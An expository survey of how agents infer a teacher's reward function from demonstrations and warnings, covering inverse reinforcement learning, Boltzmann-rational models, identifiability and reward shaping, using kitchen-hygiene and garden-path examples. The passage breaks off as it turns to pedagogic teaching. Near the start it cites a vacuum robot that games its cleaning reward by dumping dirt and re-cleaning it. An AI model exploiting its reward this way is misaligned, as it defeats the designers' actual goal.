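# How agents learn from a teacher's demonstrations and warnings

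## Background: tasks, rewards and three ways to learn from a teacher

A learner, such as a child, an apprentice cook, a robot or a computer program, may not know what to aim for but can get evidence from a teacher who does. Artificial intelligence and cognitive science both study this problem, largely with the same mathematics. The learner does not know the *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each state or action and so specifies what the teacher wants. It can learn about the reward function from *demonstrations*, which are sequences of states and actions that the teacher performs and the learner sees, and from *warnings*, which are signals, in words or by action, that an action the learner might take or a state it might enter is bad.

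Engineers could in principle write the reward function themselves instead of having the agent learn it from a teacher, but they tend to get it wrong. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up. Learning the goal from a person seems to avoid this problem, but Milli and Dragan (2019) explain in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that a learner can interpret a person's behaviour only through some model of how that person behaves. The designer therefore has to specify that model instead of the objective.

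### Watching, being shown, being warned

A novice cook learning to handle raw chicken cannot see the germs on it. According to *Chicken and Food Poisoning*, an advice page from the US public health agency CDC, one package in 25 at the grocery store carries Salmonella, and about a million people in the United States get sick each year from contaminated poultry. Trial and error works poorly here, because a cook who never washes their hands will usually not make anyone ill, and when someone does fall ill the cause is hard to trace. Raw chicken juice on a salad is an example of a *hazard*, which here means a state or action with a large negative reward that the learner cannot recognise as such by itself.

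The novice might watch someone cook. This is *passive observation*, in which the cook acts for their own purposes and takes no account of the learner. Watching a televised cooking contest is one example. Enes, Kaptan and Meyer (2025), in *Food Safety and Waste Management in TV Cooking Shows*, coded 21 episodes each of the British and Turkish editions of *MasterChef*. They counted a breach of personal hygiene every 57 seconds in the British edition and every two and a half minutes in the Turkish one. The contestants are cooking for the judges and against the clock. A viewer who assumed that their behaviour reflected everything that matters in a kitchen would conclude that hygiene matters very little.

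A careful cook is a better model, but still an incomplete one, because efficient behaviour avoids the situations a beginner most needs to know about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person making coffee while a robot watches. Someone who makes a cup efficiently never has reason to show the robot where the spare coffee is kept, or what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hot plate.

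Now suppose the cook knows that the novice is watching and wants the novice to learn. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, illustrate the difference with a cook preparing chicken. A cook who is just making dinner works as efficiently as possible while keeping the other food clean, whereas a cook who is *showing* a novice makes sure the novice sees the hand-washing, and perhaps exaggerates it. The physical actions may be nearly the same, but the purpose has changed from making dinner to changing what someone else believes. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, call the first kind of action instrumental and the second belief-directed. They note that real teaching usually mixes the two, since a father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes also wants the shoes tied.

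There is some evidence that seeing an example changes what people do in the kitchen. Koch, Lohmann and colleagues (2021), in *Kitchen Hygiene in the Spotlight*, randomly assigned 65 people to watch a cooking video in which the chef's hygiene was exemplary, poor or out of view, and then had them cook the dish in a laboratory kitchen. Those who saw good hygiene committed fewer lapses than those who saw poor hygiene. That comparison alone doesn't show whether the good video helped or the bad one did harm. It also reflects what the chef did on screen rather than the chef's reasons for doing it, since the participants believed the study was about following recipes.

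Developmental psychology offers evidence that why a person acts matters to a learner. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) recounts an experiment by Topál and colleagues with ten-month-old infants. An adult repeatedly hides a toy under container A, then hides it under container B in full view, and infants typically keep searching under A. They did so much less when the adult left out teaching cues, such as calling the child's name and looking back and forth between child and container. One reading is that these cues led infants to treat the repeated hiding as a lesson ("the toy belongs here") rather than a series of events, which made them worse at finding the toy.

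Unlike watching and showing, a warning doesn't require the teacher to perform the task. For example, the CDC tells cooks to keep raw chicken and its juices away from ready-to-eat food. It also tells them that they don't need to wash the chicken, and mentions a study in which one in seven people who cleaned their sink after washing chicken still had germs in the sink. A demonstration probably couldn't convey the advice about washing, because an onlooker can't tell whether a cook who leaves the chicken unwashed has a reason or forgot.

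Psychologists who study fear draw a related distinction. *Watch and Learn*, a review of how people learn to recognise threats, separates direct experience (a dog bites the child), observation (the child sees someone else get bitten or back away from the dog) and verbal instruction. What a child observes can be both a demonstration and a warning, as when an adult snatches a hand back from a stove.

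Words and demonstrations have different weaknesses. *Show or Tell?* (2020) varied what teacher and learner could both see, and found demonstration "robust but nonspecific". Teachers who demonstrated behaved much the same whatever the two sides could see, while teachers who used chat had to change their language. Language was more precise when it worked, but it could be incomplete. Many teachers who shared a full view with the learner named the most valuable objects at once and mentioned the worthless ones late or never.

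A warning can also carry much less information than a sentence. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes EPO-Safe, a method in which artificial agents receive a single bit signalling danger and use it to work out written safety rules. In one test world, after one round of experience, an agent wrote that certain cells were dangerous to enter from the north and safe to enter from the west. It had to infer this rule by combining the signal with its own record of where it had been.

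### Where the subject comes from

Research on learning from a teacher draws on inverse reinforcement learning, the psychology of teaching and the theory of optimal teaching. In computer science, Stuart Russell proposed *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form, which is to recover the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds good behaviour. Psychologists, meanwhile, were studying how people teach concepts by example. For teaching "even number", the examples 2, 18 and 202 are clearly better than 2, 2 and 2, although random draws with replacement from a finite list would produce either sequence equally often. Shafto and colleagues built a mathematical account of how teachers choose such examples and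 how learners interpret them. In the theory of optimal teaching, associated with Goldman and Kearns among others, a teaching set is a collection of examples that rules out every concept except the intended one, and the goal is to find the smallest such set. Cakmak and Lopes applied that idea to rewards in 2012, with a teacher who picks the starting points from which an expert performs, so as to leave an IRL learner with as little uncertainty as possible. By 2016, Ho and colleagues had combined IRL with the psychology of teaching, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had recast the exchange as an *assistance game*, in which human and machine share one reward function that only the human knows.

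### A task in symbols

Nearly all of this work describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has five parts, written $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states the world can be in.
- $A$ is the set of actions available to the agent.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step. Some papers attach it to the state alone.
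- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include any history that matters. In the kitchen, the state must record whether the knife has touched raw chicken, or the model cannot represent the danger of slicing a tomato with it. In the simplest versions of the learning problem, the learner knows every part of the MDP except $R$.

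Several of the experiments use the same *gridworld*, a board of square tiles on which an agent moves one step up, down, left or right. Reaching the yellow goal tile earns 10 points and ends the round. White tiles are always safe and worth 0. The other tiles are orange, purple or cyan, and each colour is either safe (0 points) or dangerous (minus 2), independently of the other two, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible reward functions. An uninformed learner can't tell which colours are dangerous by looking at them, so it has to find out from somebody who knows.

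Ho and colleagues introduced this grid in *Showing versus Doing*, and Milli and Dragan later reused their data. The 2020 paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues explains why the grid uses colours. If the learner only had to repeat the same walk on the same board, the best lesson would be to do the task and let the learner copy it, so showing would look the same as doing. A fact about orange tiles carries over to a new board, so the teacher has something to convey beyond the route.

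A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state; it is a complete description of how an agent behaves. To say how good an action is, one needs its *Q-value*: the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. The best achievable Q-values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

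The bracket adds the reward for this step to the discounted value of the best next action, and the sum averages this total over the possible next states.

Suppose the yellow goal is two steps away across an orange tile, or four steps away round it on white tiles, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If orange is dangerous, going straight across is worth $-2 + 0.99 \times 10 = 7.9$ and walking round is worth $0.99^3 \times 10 \approx 9.7$, so the best policy is to walk round. If orange is safe, going straight across is worth 9.9, so the best policy is to go straight across. The best route depends on the reward function, so an onlooker can learn something about the rewards from the route.

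### From behaviour back to reward

People don't always take the best action, and a model that assumed they did would be brittle: one careless step onto a dangerous tile would rule out the true reward function for good. The usual remedy is to treat the teacher as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that better actions have exponentially higher probability:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\{Q^*_R(s,a)/\tau\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q^*_R(s,a')/\tau\}}.$$

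The subscript on $Q^*_R$ shows that the values depend on which reward function is the true one. The *temperature* $\tau$ sets how noisy the choice is. As $\tau$ approaches 0 the agent always takes a best action, and as $\tau$ grows large it chooses at random. In between, the agent takes an action less often the further its value falls below the best action's value.

Temperature has a large effect on the agent's choices. When orange is dangerous in the example above, a temperature of 1 makes the detour about six times as likely as the short cut. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) uses 0.08 to simulate someone who is simply doing the task, which raises the odds to about six billion to one. The same paper uses 3 for the imagined "doing" agent inside its model of a teacher, which lowers the odds to less than two to one. The researchers chose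 these two values because the resulting paths looked like human ones. That is a sensible way to build a simulation, but it doesn't measure how noisy people are.

Given a rule for how the teacher acts, *Bayes' rule* turns a demonstration $d$ into beliefs about the reward. The learner starts with a list of candidate reward functions and a prior probability $P(R)$ for each. After seeing $d$, its belief in each candidate is

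$$P(R \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(d \mid R')\,P(R')}.$$

A candidate reward becomes more probable to the extent that it predicted the observed behaviour better than the other candidates did. If the learner already knows how actions change the world, $P(d \mid R)$ for a Boltzmann-rational teacher is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions, up to a factor that cancels. The learner can therefore update after every step. The coloured grid has only eight candidates, so a laptop can compute the sum in the denominator instantly. The same formula holds for a continuous range of possible rewards, but the denominator becomes hard to compute.

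In this formula, the term $P(d \mid R)$ depends on whether the agent is watching, being shown or being warned. For an oblivious expert, it is the chance that someone pursuing $R$ would act this way. For a teacher, it is the chance that someone trying to convey $R$ would choose this demonstration. For a warning, it is the chance that the teacher would have given this signal if $R$ were true.

A toy problem in Shafto, Goodman and Frank's *Learning from others* shows how much this can matter. Bob has a box with two buttons, A and B. He presses both and a light comes on, which rules out the possibility that neither button does anything. The cause might be A alone, B alone, or the two together, and the learner starts with equal belief in each.

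If Bob presses buttons at random, all three explanations remain equally likely, at one third each. Now suppose he knows how the box works and wants the light on. If both buttons are needed, he must press both. If A alone is enough, he could press A or both, so the chance that he presses both is a half. The same is true for B. Seeing him press both therefore raises the probability that both are needed to $1/(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12) = \tfrac12$.

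Now suppose that Bob is teaching. If A alone were the cause, pressing A would make a learner certain of it, while pressing both buttons would leave the learner only one-third convinced. A teacher who chooses in proportion to those numbers would press both with probability one quarter. The learner's belief that both buttons are needed therefore rises to $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$, and it approaches certainty if teacher and learner keep reasoning about each other. Only the learner's assumption about Bob has changed, so a learner who assumes that Bob is teaching when he merely wants some light will be far too confident that both buttons are needed.

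### The grass and the pavement

We compare the models of demonstration using an even smaller example, adapted from Milli and Dragan. A walker has to cross a garden, either over the grass or along the pavement, and both routes are the same length. The learner, say a robot that will later have to cross the same garden, knows that the pavement is always allowed. It does not know whether the grass is allowed or forbidden, and gives each possibility a prior probability of one half.

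There are two candidate reward functions. One gives both routes the same reward, and the other adds a penalty for crossing the grass. The walker knows which is true. The robot sees the walker take one of the routes once, and must estimate how likely it is that crossing the grass carries no penalty.

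## Inferring a reward by watching, and what watching leaves undecided

The robot's estimate of the reward depends on how it thinks the walker chooses. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the robot assumes the walker is a *literal teacher*, someone who is just getting to the other side without considering who might be watching. The robot is then a *literal learner*, which treats the walker as Boltzmann-rational and updates the probabilities of its two candidate rewards by Bayes' rule.

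### One walk across the garden

If the grass is fine, both routes are worth the same, so a Boltzmann-rational walker takes each with probability one half, whatever the temperature. Suppose that if the grass is forbidden, the penalty is large enough that the walker always takes the pavement. After seeing one walk on the pavement, the robot's estimate is

$$P(\text{fine} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + 1 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac13.$$

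A second walk on the pavement lowers the probability to $\tfrac15$, and after $n$ such walks it is $1/(1+2^n)$. It first falls below 1% after seven walks, but a single walk on the grass raises it to 1.

Avoidance is weak evidence of a hazard. A walker who is free to take either the grass or the pavement will still take the pavement half the time, so each walk on the pavement can at most double the odds that the grass is forbidden. It can do that only if the walker chooses afresh every day. If the walker settled on the pavement years ago and now takes it out of habit, later walks add no evidence.

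A walk on the grass makes us certain that the grass is fine only if we assume that the walker never slips. With a penalty of 2 and a temperature of 1, a walker crosses forbidden grass about 12% of the time. The probability that the grass is fine is then 0.36 after a single walk on the pavement, or only 0.81 after a single walk on the grass.

Avoidance is better evidence of danger when the walker gives up reward to do it. In the earlier example, the walker chooses between two steps across an orange tile and four steps round it. If this is treated as a single decision with a temperature of 1, the walker makes the detour with probability 0.86 when orange is dangerous. When orange is safe, the probability is still 0.45, because the short cut is worth only 0.2 points more than the detour. With even prior odds, seeing the detour therefore raises the probability of danger from 0.5 to 0.66. At a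 temperature of 0.08, a walker would hardly ever make a detour round a safe tile, so the same observation raises the probability to 0.93. The simulated observer in Ho and colleagues' experiments made the same kind of update over all eight colour patterns.

### From optimal experts to noisy ones

Ng and Russell's original method was not probabilistic. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended it for modelling how people and animals learn and for giving artificial agents a reward to pursue. They also expected the reward function to describe behaviour much more compactly than the policy does.

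Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward function makes the expert's behaviour optimal, for rewards that depend only on the state:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $R$ lists the rewards, one per state. The matrix $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states when the expert acts, and $P_a$ holds the same probabilities for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the long-run value of each state if the expert keeps acting as observed. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expert's action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would.

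Many reward functions usually pass this test. Ng and Russell chose the one under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In the garden example, a learner that uses this rule after seeing the pavement will conclude outright that the grass is forbidden, because the other candidate reward gives a margin of zero.

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) assigns a probability to each reward function instead of choosing one, using the Boltzmann rule for the likelihood. This method gave the figure of one third in the garden example. It also gives the robot a measure of its uncertainty, which matters if the robot is deciding whether to ask somebody before it steps on the grass.

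Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy IRL (2008) also assumes noisy choices, but applies the noise to whole routes. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a route is proportional to $\exp(\text{total reward})$. The predictions can differ from those for a Boltzmann-rational walker, who compares actions by the best that could follow each one. Suppose that turning left leads to a single route worth 10, and turning right leads to a fork with three routes worth 9.5 each. At a temperature of 1, a Boltzmann-rational walker compares 10 with 9.5 and turns right 38% of the time. Under maximum entropy, the walker chooses among all four routes and turns right 65% of the time, because three of them are on the right.

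Ziebart later extended the idea to environments with random outcomes and called the result *maximum causal entropy*. In this version, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend this as a rough model of people with limited attention. Their example is a traveller who takes the direct train even though a route with several changes would be slightly faster if no connection failed.

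### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

So far the robot has had limited data. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data would single out one reward function. Even if the learner watches long enough to know exactly what the expert does in every state, it still won't know the reward function.

One candidate that always survives for an optimal expert is the reward that is zero everywhere. Someone who cares about nothing is free to behave in any way at all, including the way the learner has just seen. In the inequality above, $R = 0$ is a solution for every world and every policy, so no number of further observations will remove it. Units are just as invisible. Amin and Singh show that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, never changes what is optimal. State rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) describe the same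 person. They call this *representational* unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. (The constant has to go to every state for ever. In the coloured grid, where reaching the goal ends the round, an extra point per step would reward dawdling.)

The walker's mistakes help the learner estimate the size of the penalty. If the learner knows that the temperature is 1 and sees the walker on the grass in 12% of many walks, it can conclude that the penalty is about 2. A walker with no preference would be on the grass half the time. The learner needs to know the temperature because a penalty of 20 at a temperature of 10 also gives 12%.

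*Potential shaping* is harder to notice. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ when it moves to $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ on its next step. Discounting makes the later loss worth exactly $\gamma\Phi(s')$, so the two cancel. Over an endless path, only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every route from that state.

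We can check this in a world with two states, A and B. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The table gives a reward function and two shaped versions of it, both with $\Phi(A) = 0$.

| Move | Original | With Φ(B) = 10 | With Φ(B) = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | −90 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | 100 |

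With the original rewards, staying in B forever is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. From A, moving to B at once is worth 18 and waiting one step first is worth 17.2. From B, staying is worth 20 and leaving is worth 16.2. Setting $\Phi(B) = 10$ lowers both values in B by 10, to 10 and 6.2, and setting $\Phi(B) = -100$ raises them by 100. Neither changes the values in A. Under all three reward functions, moving beats waiting by 0.8 in A and staying beats leaving by 3.8 in B, so neither an optimal nor a Boltzmann-rational expert would behave differently.

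The columns nevertheless describe agents that want different things. In the original, being in B gives more reward than being in A. In the second version, being in either gives the same reward, but the agent gets an extra reward for arriving in B. Someone who only watches the agent can't tell whether it likes being in B or likes getting there.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains. For an expert with the entropy bonus described above, they proved that every reward function consistent with a policy $\pi$ has the form

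$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $\lambda$ is the temperature and $v$ can be any function of the state. Whatever $v$ the learner picks turns out to be the value function of the resulting reward, so behaviour alone carries no information about how valuable the states are. The count is simple. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy fixes only $n(k-1)$ numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state. In the two-state world, the learner is looking for four rewards and can pin down two.

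Work from the past two years has extended and used this result without removing the freedom. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces this freedom to choice probabilities depending only on differences between the actions available in a state, and uses a normalisation to pick one reward function from the set. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares normalisations from econometrics and machine learning. A normalisation is a convention that gives every researcher the same answer from the same data, but that answer may not be what the expert wants. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same closed form and assumes that the reward is sparse or has low rank. This approach can find the true reward if the assumption holds.

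*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to continuous worlds and adds another source of ambiguity, the things the expert never does. This matters most for hazards. If a purple tile sits in a corner of the grid, far from the expert's route to the goal, an efficient expert takes the same route whether purple is safe or dangerous, so the learner's probability that purple is dangerous stays at one half. Amin and Singh handle this formally by letting the learner fill in the unvisited states with any behaviour that makes the whole policy optimal.

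Even when the expert steers round a tile, the learner finds out only a lower bound on that tile's penalty. An optimal walker detours round the orange tile whenever its penalty is more than about 0.2 points, so a penalty of 0.3 and a penalty of a million lead to the same walk. Randomness in the walker's choices doesn't help much either, because a walker who almost never steps on a tile with a penalty of 10 also almost never steps on one with a penalty of 1,000.

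### When the learner's world differs from the expert's

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward. Skalse and Abate first consider a learner that will act in the expert's environment, with the same dynamics and discount rate. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational or follows maximum causal entropy, every reward function that fits its behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, so the ambiguity does no harm.

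An expert who is always optimal reveals less. The reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour will have the same best policy, but except in the very smallest worlds they can rank all the other policies differently. This is a problem for a robot that is too wide for the pavement and needs to know which of the remaining routes is least bad. The reward functions are also only guaranteed to share a best policy if the expert sometimes takes each action that is equally good. A walker who always sticks to the pavement when the grass would do just as well breaks this condition.

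If the discount rate changes from 0.9 to 0.89, staying in A forever is worth about 9.1 in every column of the table. With the original rewards, moving to B is worth 16.2, so the agent should move. With the rewards in the last column, moving gives a reward of -90 and leads to a state worth 109.1, for a total of $-90 + 0.89 \times 109.1 = 7.1$, so the agent should stay. A learner that had settled on the last column would therefore make the wrong choice at 0.89, even though it would have imitated the expert perfectly at 0.9.

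Skalse and Abate prove that this holds in general. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. If the distance is small, optimising one reward instead of the other is guaranteed to lose little. If the discount rate changes at all, and the agent's actions have any effect on where it goes, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old behaviour are at distance 1 from each other in the new setting.

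The same holds if the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate's example is a slippery gridworld, where an agent that steps right lands directly right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work likewise. One reward function gives 3 for landing directly right, −3 for landing directly left, and 0 for anything else. Another gives −3 for landing directly right and 3 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left, and 0 for anything else. On the slippery grid, both give an average reward of 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down, so no behaviour could distinguish them. If the grid is no longer slippery and each step goes where the agent aims it, the agent steps right under the first reward function and left under the second.

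Potential shaping, as defined above, is safe when the dynamics change, because the added rewards cancel on any path as long as the discount rate is the same. Cao and colleagues' version is unsafe because it attaches the reward to the state and action, which builds in the old transition probabilities. The unvisited tiles become a problem when the layout changes or the learner starts from somewhere else. If the goal is now behind the purple tile, the robot has to rely on its prior about purple.

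These theorems concern the worst case over all possible reward functions, and a learner that starts with some knowledge does better. No two of the eight candidates in the coloured grid are shaped versions of each other, so a learner with this prior would never consider anything like a prize of 100 for leaving B. But the learner then needs to be right about what can affect the reward. If danger came from a tile's position instead of its colour, the learner would apply the wrong lesson to the next board.

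### Several environments and several experts

Two reward functions that produce the same behavior at one discount rate can produce different behavior at another. This makes it risky to transfer an inferred reward to a new discount rate, but it also lets a learner narrow down the reward by watching the expert at both rates. For example, a learner who saw the two-state agent at 0.9 and again at 0.89 could rule out the last column of the table. Cao and colleagues proved that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it watches an expert act on the same reward under two different discount rates, or under sufficiently different dynamics.

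*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether two experts are enough to determine the reward. The test applies Cao and colleagues' formula to each expert, with value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$. Both resulting expressions equal the same reward, so subtracting one from the other gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank $2n - 1$. The two-state world passes this test whenever the two experts have different discount rates.

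The method assumes that the two experts want the same thing and that the learner knows how patient each of them is. An experimenter could perhaps arrange this with robots or laboratory animals. It is harder with two people crossing a garden, who may want different things if, for example, one is wearing new shoes.

Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments. They distinguish representational ambiguity, which concerns the reward's unit and zero point, from *experimental* unidentifiability, where the behaviour seen so far doesn't separate two candidate rewards. More experiments can remove the second kind entirely. If the learner can impose any dynamics, the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically.

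The garden example suggests why so few are enough. Suppose the robot can lengthen the pavement and the walker always takes the better route. If the walker accepts an 8-metre detour to keep off the grass, the penalty for stepping on it is equivalent to at least 8 metres of walking; if not, the penalty is smaller. Each new garden can halve the remaining range of possible penalties, so ten can narrow it by a factor of about a thousand. Ten walks in the original garden, where both routes are the same length, would leave the robot 99.9% sure that the grass is forbidden but with almost no information about how bad it would be to step there.

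Learners can rarely redesign the environment, but some can choose from a fixed set of environments. For these learners, Amin and Singh show that greedily choosing the environment expected to give the most new information comes close to the best possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work used data from a single fixed environment. The assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also uses a single environment, so the ambiguity about the reward remains even though the human and machine cooperate.

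A learner may not need to identify the reward fully. The 2026 survey describes a 2022 result that environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer to new ones, even when the reward stays ambiguous. The robot's aim is to cross the next garden correctly, and several slightly different accounts of the walker's reward might all let it do so.

### Errors in the model of the expert

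Everything so far assumes that the learner is right about how the expert chooses. Skalse and Abate study how wrong the learner can be about this and still infer a reward that ranks policies correctly, given unlimited data.

An error in the temperature does no harm. If the learner believes that the temperature is 1 when it is really 2, it infers rewards half their true size, but every ranking stays the same. An error in the weight on randomness in the maximum causal entropy model is also harmless. A Boltzmann-based learner that needs only the best policy tolerates many more kinds of error, as long as the expert takes each action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. For a learner that assumes a perfectly optimal expert, Skalse and Abate find no kind of error that it tolerates.

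The result about temperature holds only with unlimited data. In the orange-tile example, after one detour, a learner that assumed a temperature of 1 arrived at a probability of 0.66, while one that assumed 0.08 arrived at 0.93. With only a few demonstrations, a wrong temperature makes the learner underconfident or overconfident.

But for all the standard models, any error in the discount rate or the dynamics, however small, makes the learner's answer wrong for some reward functions by about 0.5 or more on the scale from 0 to 1, which Skalse and Abate call a very large distance. They also cite a long line of psychological research which found that people discount hyperbolically rather than exponentially, meaning that their preference for sooner over later is steep for short delays and flatter for long ones. A learner with the standard model therefore has the wrong discounting for almost any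 human teacher.

It is less clear how bad this is in practice, because the theorems guarantee that some reward function will cause trouble but establish little about how common such functions are. Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of the expert is safe against small disturbances of the observed behaviour, but they point out that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which few real agents would have. They cite an empirical study by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that a wrong model of the person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. If that pattern is typical, better psychological models are useful even though they will never be perfect.

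### Goals or biases

A learner might instead try to infer from behaviour both what the teacher wants and how the teacher thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot succeed without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases, but the learner sees only the resulting policy.

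Without limits on the planner, any reward function can explain any behaviour. Someone who always walks on the pavement may be a rational person for whom the grass is forbidden, a creature of habit who doesn't care either way, or someone who longs to walk on the grass but gets it wrong every time. All three explanations predict the same steps, so more watching won't show which is right.

The obvious reply is that the last story is absurd, and that a learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann take this reply seriously and measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. Any program that describes a planner and a reward can also, with a few more lines, produce the policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. They then construct some explanations that are hardly any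 longer:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that grabs whatever pays most right now, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that picks whatever pays *least* right now, with that same reward multiplied by −1

These explanations are among the simplest available, but they are useless as accounts of what anyone wants. A worse problem arises from an explanation that reverses the sign of the true reward and also reverses the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This produces the same behaviour as the true explanation, and the program is longer by little more than a double negation. Preferring simpler explanations therefore cannot reliably distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

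Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the useless ones. It would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also have to take sides where people disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and sometimes with themselves. The argument is plausible, but it rests partly on the fact that nobody has yet found a simple theory. The overall conclusion holds even if the argument is wrong, because a short sensible account would only join the useless ones near the top of the list.

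Several people have suggested ways around this problem. One is to choose a programming language in which sensible accounts of human beings are short. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that such languages exist, but whoever picks one has built the answer into the choice. A second is to count running time as well as length, since the planner that maximizes immediate reward has to run the whole policy once for every action it considers. They sketch a proof that this changes little, because the planner that ignores its reward takes no extra time and the others can use a shortcut if they have access to the reward's source code. A third is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three explanations in the list, but it is easy to build others that use one trick in half of the states and another in the rest. It also fails to exclude the version with both signs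 reversed.

Watching in more environments worked very well against potential shaping, but it does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Amin and Singh could make progress only because they assumed their expert was optimal.

Looking inside the person's head is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a full house, calling Bob's bet. She may want the money and have estimated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is stronger. Her goals in the two cases are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether she was estimating from the cards or judging from Bob's play. That works only if a variable with a name like "card estimate"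 does what its name suggests, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

Asking the teacher raises a similar difficulty, because speech is also behaviour. The learner has to assume that someone who says "keep off the grass" means it.

The best reply is that people constantly infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, which they call *normative assumptions*. They do not think the learner needs many. Even the fairly weak assumption that people choose better actions more often than worse ones lets the learner rule out the most alarming case, in which the walker wants to step on the grass but never manages to.

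So the argument is decisive against a learner that starts with no view of human rationality, but much weaker against one that starts with a modest view. However, the usual modest view, Boltzmann rationality, treats every error as random, so it can't account for habit. After ten days of watching someone take the pavement out of habit, the robot in the garden will assign a 99.9% probability to the grass being forbidden, because it has no other way to explain such a consistent choice. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to have a learner infer people's biases from data in a separate step instead of assuming them and, as Skalse and Abate report, concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges.

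## Demonstrations chosen to teach

So far the walker has crossed the garden for their own reasons, and the robot has learned only from what it happened to see. Now suppose the walker notices the robot and wants it to learn the rule about the grass. If the grass is fine to walk on, the two routes are no longer equally good, because taking the pavement would leave the robot only one-third convinced of that, while crossing the grass would convince it completely. A *pedagogic teacher* chooses actions for what a literal learner will infer from them.

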